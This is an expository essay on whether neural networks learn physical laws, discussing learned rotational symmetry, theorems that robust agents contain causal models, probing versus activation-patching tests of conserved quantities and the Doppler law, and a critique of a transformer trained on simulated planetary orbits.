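*How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studies PET, a transformer that predicts the energies, forces and stresses of collections of atoms without any built-in rule about rotation. PET learns the symmetry from randomly rotated training examples, a technique called data augmentation. For one part of the stress, the equivariance error, which measures how far predictions fail to rotate with the atoms, rose during training because the untrained network had predicted values close to zero, which are trivially symmetric.

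In the trained network, the median ratio of equivariance error to total error was 10% for energies, 31% for directly predicted forces and 26% for stresses. Equivariance error makes up a smaller share of the squared error. The squared error averaged over all rotations is the squared equivariance error plus the squared error of the averaged prediction, so a ratio of 31% corresponds to only about a tenth of the squared error. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and Maser (2025) measured the share of the loss due to equivariance error in other molecular tasks and found that it fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. They conclude that learning the symmetry is easier than learning the main task.

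Whether a small error is acceptable depends on the use. The networks in *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026), which estimate how rod-like molecules line up, had errors of several hundredths even after data augmentation, roughly 10,000 times the error of networks with the symmetry built in. If a law keeps its form exactly, a network trained with augmentation learns only an approximation to it.

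Networks sometimes learn the symmetry from the data alone. In the 2025 turbulence study, networks learned to sharpen coarse images of a turbulent flow. Those trained on the middle of the flow had lower equivariance errors than those trained near its boundary, where the flow has a preferred direction. A network may therefore learn a symmetry because its training examples happened to point in every direction, much as it learns a coincidental pattern in the data.

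### Must a robust agent have learned a causal model?

An examiner can test a system under only a few changes in conditions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what follows if a system copes with all such changes. They consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes one decision, and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. Predicting a force fits this description, with the prediction as the decision and the squared error as a penalty. The agent's regret, δ, is the amount by which its average score falls short of the best possible.

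They prove that if an agent's regret stays at or below δ under every local intervention and every random mixture of them, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of the environment. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as "set the mass to 2". The model is exact at zero regret, and for small regret its errors grow in proportion to δ.

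An agent's decisions can reveal a probability. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is on, which happens with an unknown probability p. The examiner announces that the lamp will be forced off with probability q and otherwise left alone, so the chance that it is on becomes (1 − q)p. A perfect agent switches its bet when this chance falls below ½. If it switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Repeating the procedure after setting another variable shows whether that variable affects the lamp.

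The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The decision must not influence the parts of the environment that affect the score. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this one.
- The best decision must depend on the environment, since otherwise an agent could succeed while ignoring it.
- The examiner knows the scoring rule, and the agent knows which intervention has happened.
- Each variable has finitely many values, and a negligible set of finely tuned environments is excluded. In one of these, a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and never its average.

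The agent must also do well under interventions on everything that affects its score, including things it cannot observe. No one has shown anything close to this for a real network, so the theorem is most useful for concluding that a network without the causal model must do badly under some intervention, though it does not identify which. Model C, for instance, has low regret when distance changes, but it has no input that could indicate that the mass has doubled.

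The agent has also "learned" the model only in a weak sense. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), theorems of this kind show that someone could extract the model from the agent's behaviour, but not how, or whether, the agent represents it internally. The paper also raises the question of whose variables the extracted model uses, which is the problem of language again. It lists as an open problem how well the extraction works with a finite sample of decisions, since the proof assumes unlimited exact queries.

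Later results loosen the assumptions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents whose actions do change their surroundings. If an agent can pursue goals made of up to n steps, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, then anyone can recover the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

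√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Richens and colleagues offer an agent a choice between two bets, that an action will work at most k times in n attempts or that it will work more often. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice gives a rough estimate of how often the action works. If the action works half the time, n = 101 and the agent is half as successful as the best possible one, the error in this estimate is at most 0.1. They also prove that nothing about how often actions work can be recovered from an agent that is good only at immediate goals.

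Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes low average regret instead of low regret on every goal and allows agents that act partly at random. He also proves that agents that see only part of the state need a memory that distinguishes the situations their goals require them to distinguish. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers the limiting case in which every state looks the same to the agent. The best behaviour may then not depend on the transition probabilities, in which case no one can recover them from it.

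Nayebi also proves that predicting the result of every intervention correctly is not enough to answer every question about what would have happened. Suppose two buttons each light a lamp half the time. In one world, a hidden coin makes both buttons work or both fail. In another, exactly one works each time. Pressing one button at a time gives the same success rates in both worlds. But if the left button has just failed, the right one would have failed in the first world and worked in the second. When outcomes are certain, as in the force example without its measurement errors, the tests of counterfactuals and interventions require the same knowledge.

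### Shifting the training data

Interventions on a physical system also change the data that a network learns from. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, studied how a network responds to such shifts (the first author is Rohan Hitchcock, not Woodward's co-author Christopher). They borrowed their measure from the physics of magnets. If h is a parameter of the data, the susceptibility is

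χ(h) = (1/nβ) × ∂/∂h E[φ(w)]

Here φ(w) is the loss on some data for a network with weights w, the average is over weights close to the trained ones, and nβ controls how strongly the sampling favors weights with low loss.

Their first system was a 16 by 16 grid in which each cell was filled with probability h. They kept only grids in which filled cells formed an unbroken path from bottom to top. A transformer with 15 million weights learned to predict the cells one after another, on data with h between 0.35 and 0.6. Over training, the overall susceptibility shrank towards zero at every h, which the researchers take to mean that the network had adjusted to the whole range. They then looked only at cells that had to be filled for the path to exist. For those cells, the measure suggested that the rule about paths was easier to learn from sparsely filled grids. When they retrained networks on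 more of these grids, the networks did learn the rule faster.

In a second system, of grains colliding in a box, the susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network began to handle collisions.

The retraining experiment is good evidence that the measure identifies which conditions teach a rule, but much weaker evidence about invariance. A susceptibility describes how the weights would respond to a slight shift in the data, and the rule about paths was the same at every h. The experiment therefore did not test whether the network's version of the rule would still hold under a change the network had not been trained for.

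### Invariant under what?

If "invariant" means only "stable under some changes", every pattern is invariant, including the one about the coins in Goodman's pocket. If an examiner measures where a relation holds and calls that its domain, the relation is invariant within its domain by definition. Calling a relation invariant therefore means little unless the range of changes is stated.

Woodward's first reply is to test a relation by intervening on its own variables, which excludes the coins and the barometer. This requirement is weak, since the cubic meets it. His second reply is to compare the domains in which relations hold, which ranks the cubic below 1/r², and 1/r² below M/r². But for many pairs of relations, neither domain contains the other. For example, the cubic multiplied by M holds for many masses but only at short distances, while 1/r² holds at every distance but only for one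 mass.

For such cases Woodward appeals to the changes that matter most in a given science. Physicists care about rotations and changes of frame, while economists care about changes in prices and information and accept that their theory of choice would fail after brain surgery. He bases these priorities on what each science has already found to be invariant, so they are more than a matter of taste. But the standard can then vary from one subject to another, which someone who wants a single definition of a law will dislike. Lange avoids this variation because, on his account, a set of truths determines which suppositions it must hold under, but the whole set then has to be tested at once.

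In testing a network, a standard that varies with the subject does little harm if researchers fix the range before looking at the results. A claim such as "right to within 0.05 for distances from 1 to 10 and masses from 1 to 5" could turn out to be false. Researchers need to be equally specific when they claim that a small part of a network computes a law.

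## Where in a network should a law be looked for?

Lewis's laws are sentences, the axioms and theorems of a deductive system. A network contains no sentences, only weights and a recipe for combining them. Anyone who says that a network has learned a law therefore has to say what in the network stands in for the sentence. There are four plausible candidates:

- the function from inputs to outputs;
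- a formula that a search program distils from that function;
- a computation that some of the network's parts carry out;
- the way the network learns from new data.

### The function and the formula

Nearly every test so far has examined the function the network computes. This function fits the regularity account because it amounts to a universal statement, and it fits Woodward's account because it relates quantities that someone can change. Writing out the 151-weight network as an equation even turns its function into a sentence, but one far too long to belong to Lewis's best system.

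If the function passes, the network gives the right answers over the tested range, but we still don't know how it produces them, since a long enough table of stored forces would also pass.

On Lewis's account a law should be short, and symbolic regression on the network's outputs can produce a short formula. But the formula may not describe the network outside the sampled range. Symbolic regression on the cubic's outputs found 1/r², which is a better law of force than the cubic itself. The formula has this form partly because the search allowed division, since a search without it would have returned a polynomial.

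An examiner can check how much the network contributed by running the same search on the raw data. If the search returns the same formula, the network did little more than smooth the readings. The examiner can also compare the formula's predictions with the network's outside the sampled range. A formula that predicts the network's mistakes there is better evidence about the network than one that predicts the true force.

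### Does a pendulum network use energy?

Liao and Cao (2026) similarly argue in *The Objective Decides* that distilling a law from a trained model shows that the law can be recovered, but not that the model's own computation depends on it. Testing for that dependence requires changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes accordingly. This third candidate, the network's inner computation, suits Woodward, who judges relations by interventions. It also suits philosophers who think that laws govern, because the inner computation produces the outputs, whereas a distilled formula only summarises them.

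Liao and Cao trained small networks, each with fewer than 100,000 weights, to predict the next state of a physical system from its present state. A pendulum's state consists of its angle θ and its angular speed ω. Its energy, in suitable units, is

E = ½ω² − g cos θ

and stays constant as it swings. For each input, a network's inner layers produce lists of numbers called activations. Liao and Cao fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to the energy, a method called linear probing, and it matched with an R² of 1.00. Researchers often read such a match as evidence that a network uses the quantity.

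To test that reading, Liao and Cao took pairs of states. They replaced the energy part of the first state's activations with that of the second, then let the network finish its prediction. Over many pairs they calculated

τ = correlation(change in output, change in energy)

A τ near 1 means that the output follows the substituted energy, and a τ near 0 means that it does not. For the pendulum, τ was −0.01. They then kept the network's weights fixed and trained a new output stage on the same activations to give the angle at which the pendulum turns back, which depends only on the energy. With this output, τ was 0.97.

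| System and conserved quantity | R² of the probe | τ for the next state | τ for the new output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Particle pulled towards a centre, angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Orbit under a 1/r² force, energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Poseidon-B on fluid flow, kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The same gap appears in Poseidon-B, a public model with 158 million weights, so it is not limited to tiny networks. Other researchers trained Poseidon-B to predict fluids and similar systems.

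The last column is less surprising than the one before it. An output stage trained to report a quantity that depends on energy will draw on the part of the activations that carries energy. A τ near zero does not prove that the prediction stayed the same. More energy should make a pendulum swing faster in whichever direction it is moving, and the opposite changes for pendulums moving left and right could cancel in a correlation. The figures for linear momentum are also unreliable. For a system of two bodies joined by a spring, the paper gives τ = −1.02, although no correlation can be below −1, and it gives −0.69 elsewhere.

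Even if the networks made no use of energy, they may still have learned the law that it is conserved. A pendulum's angle and speed determine its next state, so a network can predict that state correctly without calculating the energy, and its predictions will still conserve energy. Similarly, Newton's laws do not mention a pendulum's energy, but its conservation follows from them. On versions of Lewis's account that count theorems as laws, the conservation of energy is a law whether or not anyone uses it to derive anything else. Liao and Cao's method can show that the network does not use it as an axiom.

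Their most practical result comes from twelve models trained on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. On data where the shortcut no longer worked, six models were right every time and the other six only 14% of the time. The difference between the two values of τ was about 0.66 for the successful models and −0.13 for the others, and it correlated with accuracy at 0.97. Because the models fell into two groups, this correlation mainly shows that the measure separates the groups, which the probe could not do.

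### A radar network and the Doppler law

When a radar beam bounces off a moving body, its frequency shifts by

f = 2v/λ

where v is the speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the wavelength. This is the Doppler law. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, asked whether a transformer with 3.2 million weights had learned it. The network receives the positions of 53 markers on a walking person and predicts the radar's readings. Neither the speeds nor the frequency shifts appear in its training data as such, so it has to work them out.

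Chen and colleagues list four gaps in earlier methods for examining such networks:

1. No measure checks a network against a law over a continuous range of imagined changes.
2. No test establishes whether the part of a network that seems to compute a law does so throughout the law's domain of validity.
3. No procedure verifies, inside the network, what the law forbids or leaves unchanged.
4. No method quantifies how a physical quantity passes from one part of the network to another.

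They claim to close the first two gaps and to lay the groundwork for the others.

Their method is to edit the recorded walks. They multiply the part of each movement that points towards or away from the radar by a number α, and leave the sideways part alone. With α = 0.3, for example, the person approaches and recedes at 30% of the original speed, and by the Doppler law the frequency shifts should also fall to 30%. For each α they calculate m(α), the factor by which the average shift in the network's output changes. The score is, in essence,

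score = 1 − Σ(m(α) − α)² / Σα²

A perfect network would score 1, and a network whose output ignored the edits, so that m(α) was always 1, would score about −2. The network tested scored 0.988.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the parts responsible. The network has 18 components, made up of attention heads, which combine information from different markers or moments, and feed-forward blocks, which process the result. The researchers ran the network on an original walk but gave some components the activations those components had produced on the edited walk, a technique called activation patching. If those components carry the law, the output should change as though the whole walk had been edited. Patching nine of the 18 components recovered 91% of the score. Patching only the other nine gave a score of about −2.5, which is no better than ignoring the edits. As a control, the researchers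 gave the nine main components activations from unrelated stretches of walking, and the score fell to about −2.

Other measurements suggest how the network obtains the speed. A linear probe found almost no trace of it (R² of 0.02) before the stage that compares moments in time. No single attention head at that stage gave more than 0.21, but the circuit's heads together gave 0.76. The choice of which moments to compare mattered most. The score fell by 0.35 when Chen and colleagues patched only this choice, and by 1.31 when they patched only the information that the heads passed on. They interpret these results to mean that the network estimates speed by comparing positions at different times and adapts the interval between them to how fast the person moves.

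This is stronger evidence than a good probe result that the network uses the law, because changing the parts changes the output as the law predicts. But the score compares the network's output after each edit with its output before the edit, so a network whose frequency shifts were all three times too large would score the same. The test therefore shows that the shift is proportional to speed, but not that the constant is 2/λ.

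The range of changes was narrow too. Chen and colleagues limited α to between −1.16 and 1.16 because their radar could not resolve speeds above 2.6 metres per second, and the fastest average speed of the body in training was 2.24 metres per second. The Doppler law holds at far higher speeds. Outside these limits, both the network and its nine components departed from the law, and Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the radar's limit or the lack of training data caused this. In Woodward's terms, they established invariance over a range set by the instrument.

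Only one test examined what the law leaves unchanged. Sideways motion produces almost no Doppler shift, and changing it had little effect on the network's output. The paper also acknowledges that other kinds of edit might single out different components, and that someone has to supply the law before the method can start.

### Choosing between explanations of a network

Looking for a law in a network's inner computations again raises the problem of choosing between theories. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two groups of researchers who analysed networks trained on the same task and proposed incompatible mechanisms, each of which seemed to work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest comparing such explanations by the virtues that philosophers of science look for in theories, such as accuracy, simplicity, unification and success on new data.

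They give each virtue a definition, in most cases a mathematical one. They measure simplicity in three ways: by the number of things an explanation posits, by its length in bits, and by its Kolmogorov complexity. Another virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that good explanations are hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation E as hard to vary if no small edit would increase

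log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the data. If both terms are in bits, this is the length of the two-part message with its sign reversed, so an explanation is hard to vary when every small edit leaves the message at least as long. The formula 1/(r × r) mostly meets this standard. Changing × to +, for instance, halves the predicted force at r = 1. But replacing the 1 with M costs nothing when the mass is always 1, so this virtue cannot separate Model C from Model D.

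Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that appeal to laws, but they mean laws about networks, such as a principle that predicts which mechanisms will develop during training. An explanation could have this virtue without identifying any law of physics the network had learned.

Researchers who compared four current approaches rated compact proofs the best. This method turns an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. A better explanation gives a shorter proof and a higher guaranteed figure. Such a proof would tie a proposed formula to the network's weights, which fitting the outputs cannot do. At the time of writing, nobody knew how to extend the method to much larger models.

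Description length has also helped researchers to choose between ways of describing activations. In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey study sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as a mixture of a few entries from a large dictionary of patterns. GPT-2, an early language model, has 768 activations for each piece of text at a given layer. At 7 bits each, sending them takes 5,376 bits. An autoencoder with 25,000 entries, of which about 65 are active at a time, needs 7 bits for the strength of each active entry and log₂ 25,000 ≈ 14.6 bits to say which one it is:

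65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits

The saving is a little flattering, because the autoencoder loses about 7% of the variation in the activations.

A dictionary could instead have one entry for every possible text of 128 pieces, with only one entry active at a time. By the same formula, this would take about 2,006 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplied two numbers that its formula adds.) In another experiment, on images of handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used pen strokes that many digits share. Dictionaries that allowed too few active entries stored something close to whole training images, much as Model A stores its readings.

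A short description of the activations may still include quantities that the network never uses, such as, it seems, the pendulum's energy, so description length cannot replace interventions. The length also depends on the language chosen for the description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), likewise holds that the best explanation depends on the concepts the interpreter starts with and how they intend to use the explanation.

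### Laws as rules for meeting new cases

The first three candidates assume that a law is something a network could contain or match. Frank Ramsey's *General Propositions and Causality* (1929) instead argues that laws are rules for judging: "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G". A year earlier Ramsey had thought, as Lewis later did, that laws belong to the best deductive system, but the paper rejects this theory.

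He reached this view by asking what "all Fs are Gs" means. It looks like a long conjunction (this F is a G, that F is a G, and so on), but if there is no limit to the Fs, nobody could write the conjunction out or use most of it. *Epilogue*, a chapter on Ramsey's pragmatism, quotes his conclusion: "if it isn't a conjunction, it isn't a proposition at all." On this view, a law is neither true nor false, and someone who rejects it is declining to adopt a rule, not asserting the law's opposite.

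According to *Frank Ramsey on Induction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ramsey judged an inductive rule by how often it leads from true premises to true conclusions. By that standard, the cubic is reliable between distances of about 0.9 and 2.2, where it predicts the force to within 0.05, and useless elsewhere.

Several other philosophers have had similar ideas. Misak's *The Subterranean Influence of Pragmatism on the Vienna Circle* traces influence from the American pragmatist Charles Peirce through Ramsey and Ludwig Wittgenstein to Moritz Schlick, who regarded laws as instructions for forming statements about particular cases. Gilbert Ryle later called laws "inference tickets", licences to move from one factual statement to another. More recently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barry Ward has argued that calling a generalisation a law partly expresses an attitude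 about its suitability for prediction and explanation.

Scientists seem to treat laws as facts they discover, and defenders of the rule view have to explain why. They also have trouble accounting for sentences such as "if Newton's law is false, some other law explains the tides", because the first half implies that the law could be false, which a rule cannot be.

### What one new reading teaches

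Ramsey's view suits networks because it does not require a law to be written down anywhere. A person who follows a rule is disposed to expect certain things in new cases, and a trained network is disposed to give certain outputs for new inputs. The formula 1/r² and a network that reliably gives the same forces would then embody the same rule.

The comparison fails in two ways. A licence normally has limits, and people who use a rule often know where it stops being reliable. An ordinary network gives an output for any distance, so its disposition is more like an unlimited licence that nobody checked. Nothing in the cubic's answer of −6.6 at r = 4 marks it as less trustworthy than its answer at r = 1.5.

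People can break their own rules by mistake and then correct themselves. But a network's disposition is whatever outputs it gives, so no output can violate it, and a standard for calling an output wrong has to come from outside the network. For Ramsey, people adopt rules, and the examiner must decide which rule to hold a network to.

A disposition to extrapolate may mean the fixed network's outputs at new inputs, in which case Ramsey's view only offers another way of reading the first candidate. Or it may mean what the network predicts after training on a few new readings, which is the fourth candidate. Ramsey's rule is about expectations in particular cases, so it corresponds more directly to the fixed outputs. But physicists also use the law of gravity to learn. After measuring an unfamiliar source's pull once, they can calculate its pull at every other distance.

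Suppose an experimenter finds a second source, twice as heavy as the first, and measures a force of 2 at r = 1. A learner that fits c/r² sets c to 2 and correctly predicts 0.5 at r = 2. The cubic initially predicts 0.99 at r = 1. If gradient descent adjusts its four coefficients until the cubic fits the new reading, each rises by about 0.25, because they all affect the output equally at r = 1. The prediction at r = 2 then rises by 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), from about 0.25 to about 4, which is eight times too strong, even though the two learners gave nearly the same forces on the original readings.

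The result depends on the training procedure as well as the model. If the experimenter lets only the cubic's constant term change, the cubic now predicts about 1.25 at r = 2 instead of 4. With a large network, the result can likewise depend on which weights the experimenter adjusts, how fast and for how long. A good result therefore shows that the network and the procedure together extrapolate from sparse data as the law does, but not that the network used the law in its original task or that any of its parts computes it.

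A test that lets a network learn a new task from a little data must therefore hold the procedure fixed and compare the network with others trained in the same way. The inductive bias probe, which researchers applied to a transformer trained on planetary orbits, is one such test.

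## What do the tests say about a transformer trained on planetary orbits?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, designed the inductive bias probe for foundation models, which are large networks trained on a broad prediction task and then adapted to others. Their main example is planetary motion, which Johannes Kepler described with geometric rules and Isaac Newton explained with a law of force. They trained a transformer to predict how planets move and then tested whether it had learned Newton's law.

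### Ten million solar systems

The training data came from a simulator. Each system has one star, with a mass between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's, and one to ten planets, with masses from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of the Sun's. The planets' orbits range in size from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The simulator recorded 1,000 positions per system, a week apart in half of the systems and six months apart in the rest.

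The transformer reads and predicts tokens, which are items from a fixed list. Vafa and colleagues made the tokens by dividing the range from −50 to 50 AU into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide. Each position takes two tokens, one for each coordinate, and ten million systems gave 20 billion tokens. The network has 109 million weights and learned to predict each token from the ones before it, as a language model does with text. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on systems outside the training data.

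### A hundred small tasks

The probe tests how copies of the network, fine-tuned on small invented tasks, extend those tasks to new inputs. In one of the paper's simpler cases, the network reads the moves of a marker along a line of five places. The researchers gave each place a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 examples, each a sequence of moves with the label of the place where it ends. Then they recorded the copy's outputs for other sequences. They did this 100 times in all, with new labels each time.

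If the network keeps track of the marker's place, every copy should give the same output for two sequences that end in the same place, and the outputs should often differ for two that end in different places. Vafa and colleagues score both properties from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). The transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same place alike and 0.68 for telling places apart, although every move it predicted was legal.

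Orbits vary continuously, so the researchers needed a measure of how similar two outputs are. For two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ they define

Î(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m̂_D(xᵢ)), m̂_D(xⱼ))]

Here m̂_D is the network after fine-tuning on a small dataset D, ℓ is a loss, and h is any allowed rule for converting one output into the other. For orbits they allowed no conversion and used the squared difference, so Î is minus the average squared gap between the copies' outputs for the two inputs. A higher value means more similar outputs. They calculate the same quantity, I*, for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state of the system. The network's inductive bias towards that state is

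IB(a, b) = E[Î(xᵢ, xⱼ) | a ≤ I*(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ b]

This is the average similarity of the network's outputs for pairs whose similarity under the oracle lies between a and b. If the network extends tasks as the oracle does, a graph of the network's similarity against the oracle's is a straight line at 45 degrees.

Six numbers describe the state of a planet and its star: two for the planet's position relative to the star, two for its relative velocity, and one for each mass. Each of the 100 tasks was to predict a weighted sum of these numbers from 100 labelled examples. The result was far from the 45-degree line. The fine-tuned copies gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

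### Five formulas from one network

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer on forces. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the positions and asked for the rest. The predicted arrows were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 systems, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, took five samples of its predictions, which they call galaxies, and searched each sample for a formula. With m for the planet's mass, M for the star's and r for the distance between them, the search returned these:

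| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + M) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^M)) |

The same search on the oracle's predictions returned the true law, mM/r², all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it made up a different law for each sample.

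The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The fine-tuned network was the same each time, so its outputs form a single function. According to the appendix, each "galaxy" was a fresh random draw of 1,000 points from one set of test points. The five formulas therefore differ because the search was unstable, and at most one of them could describe the network.

Some of the formulas hardly describe anything. If the masses are in the simulator's units, m is never more than 0.001, so the second formula gives every planet the same force to within a few parts in a million. In the third and fourth, the planet's mass is in a denominator inside a sine, so a tiny change in mass can move the result anywhere between its extremes. A search tends to produce such formulas when the numbers it is fitting are only weakly related to the variables it is allowed to use. These formulas show that the network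 predicted the forces badly.

### What the positions leave out

One reason for the bad predictions may be that nobody could have made good ones from the positions alone. The pull on a planet is proportional to its own mass, but so is its resistance to being moved, and the two cancel:

acceleration = (GmM/r²) / m = GM/r²

A planet with a ten-millionth of the Sun's mass and one with a thousandth can follow the same orbit and produce the same tokens, even though the forces on them differ by a factor of 10,000. According to the appendix, the simulator computed each orbit separately, omitting the pulls between planets and treating the star's movement as negligible. Even if the simulator had recorded the star's wobble, it would rarely have shown in the tokens. For example, a planet with a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's mass at 20 AU moves a star like the Sun by 0.0002 AU, a small fraction of one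 bin.

Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. They added two labelled points from every test sequence to the fine-tuning data, so the points to be predicted differed from these only in distance. A physicist could find the remaining forces by multiplying a known force by the ratio of the squared distances. But the network had to store the two forces for each of 1,000 test sequences in its weights and recall them when that sequence reappeared, which tests memory as much as physics. The oracle didn't need to do this because it received both masses. It averaged the forces of the two training cases with the most similar states, which required no knowledge of any law. An oracle without the planet's mass would have been a fairer comparison.

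The researchers suggest that such failures occur because networks group together states that allow the same next tokens, which fits this case well. In the board game Othello, fine-tuned transformers confused different boards more often when the boards allowed the same legal moves, scoring 0.46 at telling those pairs apart and 0.63 for other pairs. Two systems that differ only in a planet's mass always have the same next tokens, so ignoring that mass is correct for the task the network trained on.

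The objection does not undermine some of the paper's other results. In the solar system test, the researchers divided the forces on each planet by the largest one, which removes the masses. For the Earth, whose orbit is nearly circular, the remaining force never falls below 0.93, so the network had to do little more than draw an arrow of length 1 pointing at the Sun. It did this badly even with about ten examples for each planet. If the researchers left the planet's mass in solar units, the 100 small tasks also hardly depended on it, because it would have added at most about a thousandth to sums that included positions of many AU.

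As a control, the researchers also trained a new transformer on ten million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, recorded relative to their common centre of mass. The masses affect these recorded positions, since the heavier body stays closer to the centre. The probe's result was again poor, and the formula search returned m₁/eʳ, which is wrong but does grow with one mass and shrink with distance. The bodies were so light, however, that at 20 AU even the heaviest pair would take more than 600 years to complete an orbit. Half the sequences cover about ten years, and over that time the path bends by only about three bins, which makes the masses hard to estimate.

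Vafa and colleagues ran a fairer test of the same skill on three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model the planet's 450 positions and ten of the forces, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. One position with its force is enough to determine the unknown masses here, but most of the models' predictions of the other forces were still poor.

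### Accuracy and length

The four tests from the philosophical accounts can also be applied to the original transformer, before any fine-tuning. It does very well on accuracy, the test for the regularity account. These are average squared errors on 200 new systems:

| Prediction | One step ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The planet's average position | 0.075 | 0.14 |
| The planet's previous position | 0.00012 | 0.040 |
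| The transformer | 0.000000019 | 0.000037 |

The figure for the average position is far too small to be in squared AU, so the scale probably sets 50 AU equal to 1. If so, the transformer's typical error one step ahead is about 0.007 AU, or half a bin. R² makes any method look good on this task, because guessing that the planet has not moved already gives about 0.998. The 100-step figure is more informative, though Vafa and colleagues report an uncertainty nearly as large as the figure itself.

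The best system account also requires a short summary, and a two-part code can measure its length. Vafa and colleagues did not do this calculation, but their published settings allow an estimate. Listing the data directly takes log₂ 7,000 ≈ 12.8 bits per token, or about 256 billion bits in total. The network's 109 million weights, at 32 bits each, take about 3.5 billion bits, or 0.17 bits per token. The network therefore shortens the data if its loss, the average number of bits needed to correct its prediction of a token, is below 12.6, which almost any useful predictor would achieve.

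To use Newton's law, the sender has to transmit the law, a short program for applying it, and the constants of each system. Each planet needs four constants, two for its starting position and two for its velocity, and each star needs one for its mass. An average system has 5.5 planets and so 23 constants. At 32 bits per constant, which is precise enough to predict even the fastest planet's position to within a bin for 500 years, a system takes about 740 bits, including a few for the number of planets and the time step. Ten million systems take 7.4 billion bits, and the law and the program add perhaps a few thousand.

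To complete the comparison, we need the network's loss per token, which the paper does not report. If predictions are off by half a bin, the network might give the right bin a probability of about 77% and split the rest between the two neighbouring bins, for a loss of about 1 bit per token. This guess ignores the first few positions in each sequence, which are much harder to predict.

| Message | Model (billions of bits) | Tokens, given the model | Total |
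|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Transformer, if its loss is 1 bit per token | 3.5 | 20 | 23.5 |
| Newton's law | almost 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Kepler's laws | almost 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

On these assumptions, the transformer compresses the data about elevenfold but takes three times as many bits as the law. Most of the excess would come from its prediction errors rather than its weights. Even a network that predicted as well as the law allows would need bits for each system's constants, because it has to work them out from the positions it has seen.

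### Kepler's laws fit this world better

Kepler's laws take as few bits as Newton's because the simulator left out the forces between planets. Each planet then follows an exact ellipse, and four constants (size, elongation, orientation and the time of closest approach) fix its whole path. The simulator did not use Newton's law to compute the positions at all. It solved Kepler's equation:

2πt/P = E − e sin E

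In this equation, t is the time since closest approach, e is the elongation and P is the time of one orbit. In years, AU and solar masses, P² = a³/M, where a is half the length of the ellipse. For each time t, the program finds the angle E that solves the equation, and the planet's position is then

x = a(cos E − e), y = a√(1 − e²) sin E

before a rotation to the right orientation. The shortest program for the training data is therefore Keplerian, or as nearly so as makes no difference among billions of bits. Newton's law does better only if other facts count too, such as moons or falling bodies, and the training data contain neither.

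Newton's full law of gravitation is false in the simulated world. Suppose a planet with a thousandth of the Sun's mass passes 0.1 AU from another planet that is 5 AU from a star like the Sun. Under Newton's law, the passing planet pulls on the other planet two and a half times as hard as the star does, because (0.001/0.1²) / (1/5²) = 2.5. In the simulator, neither planet deflects the other. With up to ten planets placed at random on elongated orbits, such passes must happen in some of the ten million systems. A network that had learned universal gravitation would get those cases wrong.

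The correct answers on the counterfactual test depend on which law the examiner assumes. In this simulation, the code specifies that a star attracts each planet with a strength of GM/r² and that planets exert no force on one another. Because the transformer takes positions as input, it can be tested on starting conditions it has not seen, and it predicts new systems well if they come from the same ranges as its training data. It cannot make predictions for positions beyond 50 AU because it has no tokens for them.

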